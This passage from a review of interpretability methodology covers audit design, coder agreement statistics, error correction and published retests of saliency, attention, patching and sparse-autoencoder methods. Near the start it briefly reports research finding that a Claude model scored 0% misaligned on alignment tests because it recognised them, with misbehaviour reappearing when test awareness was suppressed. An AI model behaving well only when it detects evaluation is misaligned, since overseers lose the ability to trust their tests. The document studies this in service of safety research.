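Some researchers answer that interpretability is engineering, and that a method is good if it works. Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges its work by objective tasks that stand in for a safety goal.

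The post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They could learn that the 0% was misleading without finding the model's unique mechanism for recognising tests.

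Lin and Liu reply that their demand covers only papers that use causal language, so engineers can avoid it by describing their results more plainly. That is fair, but the example shows that useful engineering can also involve causal assumptions. Reading the 8% as the behaviour that testing had hidden assumes that the edit worked by reducing the model's awareness of the test. The edit might instead have made the model behave worse in general. Subtracting other vectors of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations.

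Joshi and colleagues add that success on a stand-in task carries over to the real goal only if the task rules out methods that would pass it but fail at the goal. The DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) illustrates the difficulty. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. It had also predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this prediction proved mostly false. The team concluded that it should have tested the methods on tasks much earlier. It therefore agrees with Lin and Liu that a good validation score can be weak evidence of what a method has found, though it proposes a different remedy.

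### Whether formal disclosure is premature

Another reply is that the field is too young for formal requirements. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, observe that sciences often start out qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. Scientists discovered cells many decades before cell counts became a tool in cancer research. Physicists recorded the spectral lines of chemical elements long before Bohr used them to explain how electrons are arranged.

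This is a good reason not to require every interpretability paper to adopt a formal causal framework, but a weaker reason for leaving out assumptions, because a researcher can describe a new phenomenon without making a causal claim about it. Physicists, for example, could record spectral lines without saying what produced them. Lin and Liu say that authors may choose any framework, or none, as long as they state the assumptions their interventions already rely on.

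At least one recent paper shows that matching causal wording to causal evidence is practical. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) concerns language models that explain their own answers after a cue in the prompt has influenced them. Before giving results, it states what would count as evidence for and against the claim that the cue shaped the explanation. Recovering the cue from the model's activations isn't enough to show this, because the cue's words are in the prompt and are easy to read off early in the network. The paper concludes that favourable scores without the right controls were insufficient evidence in its experiments. It does not claim that the explanations had no causal connection to the cue.

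### "The circuit" as a name

The last reply is that phrases such as "the circuit" are only names. A researcher who has introduced a circuit needs a way to refer to it later, and "the circuit" need not imply that there are no others. Joshi and colleagues accept that their coding can't distinguish a name from a claim of uniqueness, so they also report the softer figure of 47%.

Whether the name misleads depends partly on whether another analyst would find the same circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. He ran 15,840 combinations of discovery method, ablation type, metric, prompts and other choices, taking every setting from published software or papers. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. He then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible and how many components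 it had.

Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) to a few components in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Part of this disagreement comes from size, since a circuit of 10 connections will get a different description from one of 5,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers they pointed to, the statements differed 27% of the time. The figure was 38% for random circuits of the same size, so the discovery methods do find something real. The study covers one small model and one task, and its rule for sorting layers into early, middle and late is crude. But a reader who sees "the circuit" in an abstract would probably expect a second team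 with the same model and software to point to the same part of the network, which did not happen in more than a quarter of these comparisons.

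## How claims are audited and how far the counts can be trusted

The share of overstated claims in Joshi and colleagues' audit ranged from 34% to 66%, depending on which language model did the coding. An auditor's other choices include which papers to sample, what to count in them, how much of each paper to read and what rules the coders follow. The auditor then has to check the coders' work and calculate a margin of error.

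### Choosing the papers

The sampling frame, the set of papers from which the auditor draws, can affect the resulting percentage more than anything else. Suh and colleagues got both 0.7% and 54% from one survey by dividing the same 128 papers by the number of papers in two different frames.

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, scored 10,641 claims from 872 machine learning papers for overstatement. They included only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. This was a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but reviewers may well disagree more about papers that overstate their results, so the sample is a poor guide to how common overstatement is.

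Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, came closer to a proper sampling frame. They drew 2,500 papers at random from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR, and had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas. They left out files over 10 megabytes, but their results otherwise describe those venues in the years they covered.

An auditor needs a random sample to infer from a count of zero how rare something is. Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of 30 papers. If a share p of all papers had such a section, the probability of finding none in a random sample of 30 would be (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. Finding none in a random sample of that size would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any share above about 10%.

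This bound doesn't apply because Lin and Liu chose their papers by hand. Even if half the papers in a field had the section, an auditor could pick 30 that didn't. The coders also worked from abstracts. If only one in ten papers with the section mentioned it in the abstract, a count of zero would be compatible with a true share of 95%, even in a random sample.

### Choosing what to count and what to read

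Joshi and colleagues found a gap in 53.5% of the claims they counted. Their averages by type of paper imply a rate of about 51% if every paper has equal weight. The share of papers with at least one gap would be much higher. The papers made 3.7 claims each on average, so about 94% of them would have at least one gap if gaps occurred independently. The real share is probably lower because gaps tend to cluster in the same papers, but an auditor could still accurately report gaps in either half of claims or most papers.

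In Bianchi and colleagues' study, GPT-5 flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, but most of the mistakes were minor. Between 24% and 36% of the papers, depending on the venue, had at least one potentially substantive mistake. Keane and colleagues counted methods rather than papers, and found that 7% had been compared with a rival in a user study.

Longer papers give a coder more to find. In Bianchi and colleagues' data, the average number of flagged mistakes in a NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, but over the same period the conference began to require appendices in the main file. The researchers therefore reran the checker on only the first ten pages of each paper and still found an increase.

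An audit of validation carries the opposite risk, because auditors who read too little of a paper can miss its tests. Of Joshi and colleagues' 186 claims, 135 came from abstracts. Abstracts are a good place to find claims because they are what most people read, but the control experiment that supports a claim may appear only in an appendix. Auditors who take claims from abstracts therefore need to look for evidence in the whole paper.

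### Writing the codebook

In a small sample, a small change to a coding rule can greatly change the count. Lin and Liu found explicit causal claims in two of their first ten abstracts, excluding phrases such as "causal interventions" that only named a method. Counting any use of the word "causal" would raise the total to five.

A badly worded question can also distort the counts. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to label whether each paper compares its method with existing ones or introduces a completely distinct approach, but a paper can do both. The model labeled 74% of papers "yes", meaning that they make a comparison. Some of the remaining 26% may also make one but have been labeled "no" because their approach was new.

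Rules that depend on wording have become harder to apply because many researchers now revise their papers with AI. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from papers that predate ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra, which made the most changes, softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%. When asked only to polish the text, none of the models added unsupported qualifications.

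If an audit found more cautious wording in 2026 than in 2021, the cause might be the writing software rather than better experiments. An audit that records which experiments a paper reports is less exposed to this problem than one that scores its verbs. Some of the change in wording would still be an improvement. Two PhD students compared GPT-6-astra's versions with the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected overstated claims, although most of the qualifications it added were redundant.

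### Measuring agreement between coders

Auditors usually have two people code the same papers and report how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading on its own, because coders who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random, at that coder's usual rates.

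For the question of whether a paper discloses its identification assumptions, Lin and Liu report a raw agreement of 0.57 and a kappa of 0.26. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.42:

κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.15 / 0.58 = 0.26

The coders agreed on 57% of papers, but would have agreed on 42% by chance. Their agreement was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

The published figures also make it possible to work out how the coders disagreed. Lin and Liu give a second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which is only 0.14. Alpha calculates chance agreement from both coders' labels pooled together, so it falls below kappa when one coder uses a label much more often than the other. Neither coder recorded a dedicated section, which left two labels in use, "partial" and "none". For 30 papers, only two tables fit all three figures. This is one of them:

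| | Coder 2: partial | Coder 2: none |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: partial | 10 | 13 |
| Coder 1: none | 0 | 7 |

The other table has 7 papers that both coders called partial and 10 that both called none. In both tables, the same coder is stricter in all 13 disagreements. That coder would report that 33% of papers partly disclose their assumptions, and the more lenient one would report 77% (23% and 67% in the other table).

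Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions in a form that readers can easily identify. The one-sided pattern suggests a simpler explanation, that the coders had different thresholds for "partial". A clearer rule with worked examples might have fixed this. When another person recoded the 30 papers, the kappa between their labels and the agreed ones was only 0.08. None of this affects the finding that no paper had a dedicated section, since the coders never disagreed about it.

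Kappa can be low for a rare label even when the coders are careful. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had researchers mark claims, and the evidence for them, in machine learning papers. Kappa was 0.66 for claims and 0.30 for evidence, which made up less than 0.3% of the text. Suppose two coders each mark 3 sentences out of 1,000 and have one in common. They agree on 99.6% of sentences, but they would agree on 99.4% by chance, so kappa is 0.33. Auditors should publish the table of counts along with kappa, so that readers can tell whether a low value comes from a rare label or a vague coding rule.

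### Why claims from one paper are not independent

Joshi and colleagues found a gap in 99 of 185 claims. If the claims were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.535 × 0.465 / 185) = 0.037

and the 95% interval would run from 46% to 61%. But a researcher who writes "the circuit" in one sentence will probably write it again in the next, so a second claim from the same paper adds less information than a claim from a new paper. In the extreme case, where every claim in a paper had the same status, the audit would in effect have 50 observations, and the interval would run from 40% to 67%.

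The published interval, 44% to 63%, lies in between. Joshi and colleagues calculated it with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 50 papers at random from their 50, allowing repeats, kept all the claims from each paper they drew, and calculated the share with a gap. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. The interval is about a third wider than the naive one, which is the width they would expect from about 105 independent claims.

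The cluster bootstrap accounts only for variation in which papers were sampled, not for errors by the coder. An automated rerun with the same model gave 41.9%, which is outside the published interval.

### Correcting for coder error

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which also works for imperfect coders. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the coder labels yes, and specificity is the share of other cases that the coder labels no. The observed share combines correct detections with false alarms:

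observed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked their language model by themselves answering 25 randomly chosen questions about individual papers. Their answers matched the model's 88% of the time. With so few checks, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 70% to 96%.

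Suppose that both error rates were 12%, so that sensitivity and specificity were both 0.88. The model found user studies in 11% of papers and faithfulness tests in 56%. The corrected shares would be

user studies: (0.11 + 0.88 − 1) / 0.76 = −0.01
faithfulness: (0.56 + 0.88 − 1) / 0.76 = 0.58

Correcting for misses and false alarms hardly changes the figure for faithfulness, because the two errors nearly cancel when the true share is close to half. The corrected figure for user studies falls below zero, so an observed 11% would be compatible with no user studies. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate turns negative whenever the observed share is lower than the false alarm rate.

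A negative share is impossible, so the assumed error rates must be slightly wrong for that question. The false-alarm rate of any coder better than chance can't exceed the share of papers it marks yes, so the model wrongly recorded a user study in at most about 11% of the papers without one. The true rate is probably much lower, since a user study is easy to recognise. On a question about speech recognition, the model marked yes for only 0.7% of papers, so its false-alarm rate there can hardly have been 12%.

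Error rates therefore differ between questions, and nobody has measured the rate for each question. The survey produced more than 12,000 answers to 20 questions. A random check of 25 answers would miss five or six of the questions on average. The table shows how much this matters. The second, third and fourth rows all have an accuracy of 88% or 89% on the faithfulness question.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Faithfulness tests, corrected from 56% | User studies, corrected from 11% |
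|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | 57% | 8% |
| 88% | 88% | 58% | Below zero |
| 98% | 80% | 46% | Below zero |
| 84% | 98% | 66% | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues coded every paper that passed their filter, so their figures for those papers have no sampling error. The uncertainty comes from possible coding errors. Under these assumptions, the true share of papers that report a faithfulness test could be ten percentage points higher or lower than 56%.

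*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to account properly for errors in a model's judgements. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers were similar, after first testing the model on 164 pairs with known answers. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper's bootstrap varied both the error rates and the papers, so the interval covers uncertainty from both. The interval still depends on the error rates being the same for all 65,704 pairs.

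When error rates are well measured, the correction can be tiny. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, a check of 200 items changed the estimate from 26.1% to 26.5%. Auditors can't know the correction is small until they run the check, and the items they check have to be representative. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a validation set chosen for convenience gives the wrong correction if the coder makes more mistakes on some kinds of item than on others. It recommends drawing the validation items by the same random procedure as the main sample.

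Joshi and colleagues' audit falls short of this standard. They had people adjudicate about 25 claims, but these came from five hand-picked papers that also served as worked examples for the language models. The models' accuracy on these papers may not hold for the other 45.

### Language models as coders

Language models can classify every claim several times at low cost. Joshi and colleagues spent about $139 on 1,468 classifications by eight models. Seven of the models classified all 186 claims, so their answers can be compared to see where they disagreed.

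The seven models agreed fairly well on the method's rung on the causal ladder, with an alpha of 0.66 and unanimous answers for 70% of claims. They agreed less on the rung implied by the wording, where alpha was 0.56 and answers were unanimous for only 34%. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, and the alpha for wording fell below it.

The same pattern appears between DeepSeek V3, which found the fewest gaps, and Mistral Large, which found the most. Their average rungs were almost the same for methods (1.75 and 1.77) but further apart for wording (2.17 and 2.56). The audit is therefore much more dependable as a record of which methods researchers used than as a measure of how far they overstated their results.

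Models could agree closely and still be wrong, because they were all trained on much the same papers and could misinterpret "encodes" in the same way. Joshi and colleagues therefore call the comparison a consistency check rather than a test of validity.

Planting known cases tests a coder more directly. Liao and colleagues inserted unsupported qualifications into text, and their coder recognised 97% of them. It also wrongly labelled 6% of planted claims and legitimate limitations as unsupported. An audit of validation could add a user study to some papers, remove one from others, and measure how often the coder notices. The planted cases would have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

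### Automated claim checkers

A program that audits a paper has to find the paper's claims, match each one with evidence and judge whether the evidence is enough. Accuracy falls at each step. In RIGOURATE, eight language models voted on which sentences stated a paper's own claims, and a manual check of 200 sentences found over 98% of the votes correct. When claims were matched with evidence, 91% of 100 pairs were correct.

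In the last step, which was harder, the models scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), partly by reading the paper's peer reviews. Two evaluators with PhD-level expertise rated 30 claims, and the alpha between their scores and the models' was 0.62. James and colleagues then tested whether a single model could reproduce the models' average score without seeing the reviews. On the concordance coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement, the best unmodified models reached 0.49 and a smaller model they had trained for the task reached 0.58. The last two figures measure agreement with other language models, so the only evidence of agreement with people is the check on 30 claims.

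Javaji and colleagues' benchmark, CLAIM-BENCH, tested how well models extract claims and evidence from whole papers, using human annotations as the answer key. Its score, F1, combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The best models scored 0.59 for claims and 0.47 for evidence. Two human annotators compared with each other scored only 0.76 and 0.66, so even a perfect reader could not have come close to 1. The models dated from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

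*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, addresses the hardest question, whether an experiment can support its claim. It pairs each description of an experiment from a published paper with a copy that has one added flaw, such as a metric that doesn't match the claim. The median edit changed 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder version, and saw each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, were right in both orders for 78% to 79% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Their accuracy was 86% to 88% when each order counted separately.

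These pairs were harder than average because the researchers had removed those that several models solved easily. A human check also suggested that about 14% of the pairs were invalid, so some apparent errors may not be the models' fault. The models' reasons are still a concern for auditors, because they sometimes preferred the flawed design for being more specific or following common practice. A coder with that habit would probably accept a routine deletion test without checking whether its replacement value made sense.

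Audits are more accurate on narrower questions. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes checks on whether numbers in AI-written papers can be traced to recorded results. A language model identified 97% of the traceable claims, and 89% of those it accepted were traceable. When a simple rule-based checker also had to agree, 51 of the 52 accepted claims were traceable, but the two together found only 54% of all traceable claims. A claim that fails such a check may still be true. Similarly, in an audit of interpretability papers, "no test found" may mean that the coder missed the test.

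Bianchi and colleagues measured both kinds of error for their mistake checker. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in a sample of papers, or 83%. To find out what it missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. It had flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If both rates held throughout, the true average would be

4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 = 6.4

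This is only a rough estimate, because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

An auditor doesn't have to choose between thousands of unreliable machine labels and a few hundred human ones. Prediction-powered inference uses both. A model codes every paper, people code a random sample of them, and the auditor uses the sample to correct the model's average error:

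estimate = machine's share in all papers + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

In a hypothetical audit of 2,000 papers, a language model labels 56% as including a faithfulness test. People then read a random 200 of the papers. They judge that 30 of these were wrongly labeled as including a test and that the model missed a test in 6. The average correction is (6 − 30)/200, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 44%, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.5 points. Adding the model's labels therefore reduces the margin about as much as having people read another 85 papers.

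*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased even if the machine labels are biased. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, it doesn't require constant error rates, but humans must label a random sample. A more general version multiplies the machine labels by a weight, which the auditor can reduce if the model is poor, down to zero if the estimate should use only the human labels.

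The gain depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports only a marginal improvement when machine and human preferences were weakly correlated, and adds that small samples may show no gain. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that it matters whether auditors keep the model's probabilities, such as 0.6 for yes, or reduce them to yes or no. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs.

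Human labels matter even more when an auditor compares groups, for example to see whether validation has become more common. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested how often conclusions drawn from machine labels differ from those drawn from human labels, and found that they can differ even when the models are accurate. As few as 100 human labels were better than the machine-based approaches at avoiding false discoveries. Statistical corrections reduced one kind of error but increased the other, so an auditor who uses them to avoid false trends may miss real ones.

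### An audit that could estimate the share of validated claims

None of the existing surveys can say what share of interpretability claims researchers have tested, but an audit with the following design could.

| Step | Specification |
|---|---|
| Target | Interpretability claims in papers from named venues in a stated year |
| Frame | Every paper from those venues, with a random check of papers that a keyword search rejects |
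| Sample | Random within each subfield, including applied work such as medical imaging |
| Unit | The claim, with results also reported by paper |
| Text | Claims from the abstract and conclusion; evidence from the full paper and its appendices |
| Coders | A language model for all papers; two people, unaware of its answers, for a random subset, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Checks | A table of agreements and errors for every question, plus planted cases |
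| Estimate | Prediction-powered, with a bootstrap that resamples whole papers |

For each claim, the coders would answer four questions. Is it about faithfulness, causation or helping people? Did the researchers run a test of that kind? Could the claim have failed, given the test's baseline, control or threshold? Did the result support the claim as worded? A claim would count as validated if the second and third answers were yes. The coders should count the fourth answer separately, because coders in existing audits disagreed most about wording.

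Suppose a paper on tumour detection claims that its heatmaps show the model relies on the lesion, and reports that three radiologists found the maps convincing. The coders would record the claim as not validated, because it is about faithfulness and the radiologists tested only plausibility. If the researchers had also replaced each lesion with healthy-looking tissue and compared the effect with that of an equal edit elsewhere in the scan, the coders would record the claim as validated even if the result contradicted it, but they would then answer no to the fourth question.

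Auditors should test their coding rules on papers outside the sample, then publish the codebook and planned analysis before starting the audit. They should also publish the list of papers and the labels. Joshi and colleagues released their labels but didn't name most of the papers, to avoid singling anyone out, so other people can't check those labels against the original papers.

The human part of such an audit is manageable. Estimating a share near 50% with a margin of error of 5 points would take about 384 independent claims. If claims cluster as they did in Joshi and colleagues' sample, the number rises to about 670, or roughly 180 papers. Dividing those papers equally among four subfields would give a margin of about 10 points for each. If the language model were as accurate as the one in the invented example, about 120 papers would be enough for the overall figure. Coding 2,000 papers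 by machine would cost around $700 at the average price Joshi and colleagues paid per classification, so most of the expense would be the readers' time.

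## What happened when other researchers tested published claims

An audit can record only the tests a paper reports. Other researchers sometimes retest a claim after publication, and a claim that passed the original test may fail a different one. In the best-known cases, the retest cast doubt on a popular method, and a reply then found faults in the retest.

### Saliency maps on a network with random weights

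In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the map after each step with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned what distinguishes one class from another, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

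Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a photograph without using a classifier.

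Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies an averaged gradient by the input, so the shape of a bird remained visible in the map after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several layers. But the signs of the scores had changed, which a person looking at the map would probably have missed. When the researchers took signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

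*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. Plain gradients also passed, so the paper found no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

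The original result still shows that a convincing map can depend little on the network's training. The reply shows that failing on one dataset isn't enough to reject a method everywhere. Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what the network uses. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, but in Li and colleagues' study of brain scans it highlighted the tumour even when the network's predictions were no better than chance.

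### Attention as an explanation

Many language models of the 2010s produced a vector for each word in a text. An attention layer then gave each word a weight, and the model based its prediction on the weighted average of the vectors. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap and implied that the heavily weighted words were responsible for the prediction. Jain and Wallace wrote in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested this assumption.

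Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. At 0.4, two rankings without ties put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suggest that the full encoder mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector, so a high weight on a word may not be a response to that word alone.

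They then changed the attention weights while holding the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely affected the prediction. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", and the search found weights that emphasised "was" instead but gave the same prediction. The main exception was a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words were strong evidence of the disease and changing the weights for positive cases did change the prediction.

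Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second experiment, in which Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each text. A model computes these weights with parameters trained alongside the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one valid explanation without being the only one.

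Wiegreffe and Pinter tested Jain and Wallace's claim that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions. They reproduced the original models' accuracy, then forced the attention weights to be equal for every word. F1 fell only slightly on two news datasets, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. The models hardly needed the learned weights on those datasets, so altering the weights could not reveal much there. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models from different random starting weights. For negative cases in the diabetes task, attention varied so much between these models that the large changes in attention found by Jain and Wallace were less surprising.

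Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for realistic alternatives to a model's attention weights by training whole models to make similar predictions with different weights. They then used each set of weights, original and alternative, to guide a simpler model that saw one word at a time. They argued that if the alternative weights were equally good explanations, they should guide the simpler model equally well.

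| Task | Original model, learned attention | Original model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, learned attention | Simple model, alternative attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film reviews, Stanford | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

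The scores are F1. The learned weights were much better guides than the alternatives in three of the four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. In the anaemia task, the alternatives did just as well.

This experiment shows that attention identifies words useful for the task, since a different model could use the weights. A reader of the heatmap would assume that those words also caused the original model's prediction, which the experiment doesn't show. Jain and Wallace report correlations that are evidence against this causal claim, though they acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth and that many irrelevant words in a text may lower the correlation.

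Both papers' conclusions are about LSTMs, an older type of network, and may not hold for transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work in which attention in transformers followed the grammatical structure of sentences. That would make attention useful for describing a model in general, which is different from explaining a single prediction.

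### Patching a direction that the model doesn't use

Activation patching can replace a single direction within an activation instead of the whole activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions that maximise the effect of the patch. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how a direction found this way can change the model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use it.

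Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), from an input x, then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results to get its output. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so the output equals the third. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden values | Output |
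|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the direction that combines the first and second values works as well as patching the third value, although patching either the first or the second alone has no effect. The first value differs between the two runs, and the combined patch transfers part of that difference to the second value, which then affects the output.

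Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John. They used DAS to look for a direction that records which name came first. They searched layer 8's MLP (a block that processes each word's vector separately) and its residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). They then checked each direction by removing the part they had classed as disconnected from the output and repeating the patch.

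| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

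A figure above 100% in the middle column means the model gave the wrong name a higher score on average. The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, while the direction in the residual stream kept most of it. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and that the residual stream direction faithfully represented name order.

The developers of DAS and their colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reproduced the main numbers, with 4% of answers switched in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, but argued that a direction that switches 4% of answers is the result of a failed search and nobody should have mistaken it for an explanation. They also showed that the other measure, how much of the model's preference a patch removes, can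 exaggerate the patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the model's preference, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components that each remove half of the preference could together change the answer.

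Wu and colleagues also rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction may have a disconnected part. To illustrate, they applied the test to the third value in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and reported that the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8.

The example in this calculation is too small to show whether the test works. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector. Wu and colleagues left it at the shorter length, but Makelov and colleagues' software rescales it to length 1. With rescaling, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so nothing is lost, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because this network's output depends on only one combination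 of hidden values. The general point about natural variation doesn't depend on this example.

In this case, the experiment replicated, but researchers disagreed about how to interpret it. Under either interpretation, a paper would be wrong to claim, based on the MLP direction, that this layer stores the order of the names.

The same mechanism may explain an earlier failed retest. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used patching to trace facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, to particular layers, and then changed those facts by editing the weights there. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits also worked in layers where patching had not located the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit is approximately equivalent to a patch along one direction, so it can succeed by opening a pathway that the model didn't use before.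 A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found where the model stores the fact. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues, in their supporting experiment, fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and never tested it on others.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

Researchers often judge SAE features by an automated score. One language model describes a feature after reading texts that activate it, and the score measures how well another model can use that description to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models and on copies of those models with random weights. The scores were similar, so a high score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

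This retest applies Adebayo and colleagues' test to a newer method, and its result has similar limits. A network with random weights still passes on information about the latest word in its input, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Features from a trained model may represent more abstract things and still get the same score. The retest shows that the score isn't sufficient evidence, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

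In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find the basic units of a model's computation, as researchers had hoped. They took features from a large SAE and added them one at a time to a smaller SAE trained on the same activations. Some features reduced the smaller SAE's error in reproducing the activations, showing that it had missed that information, while others duplicated what it already had.

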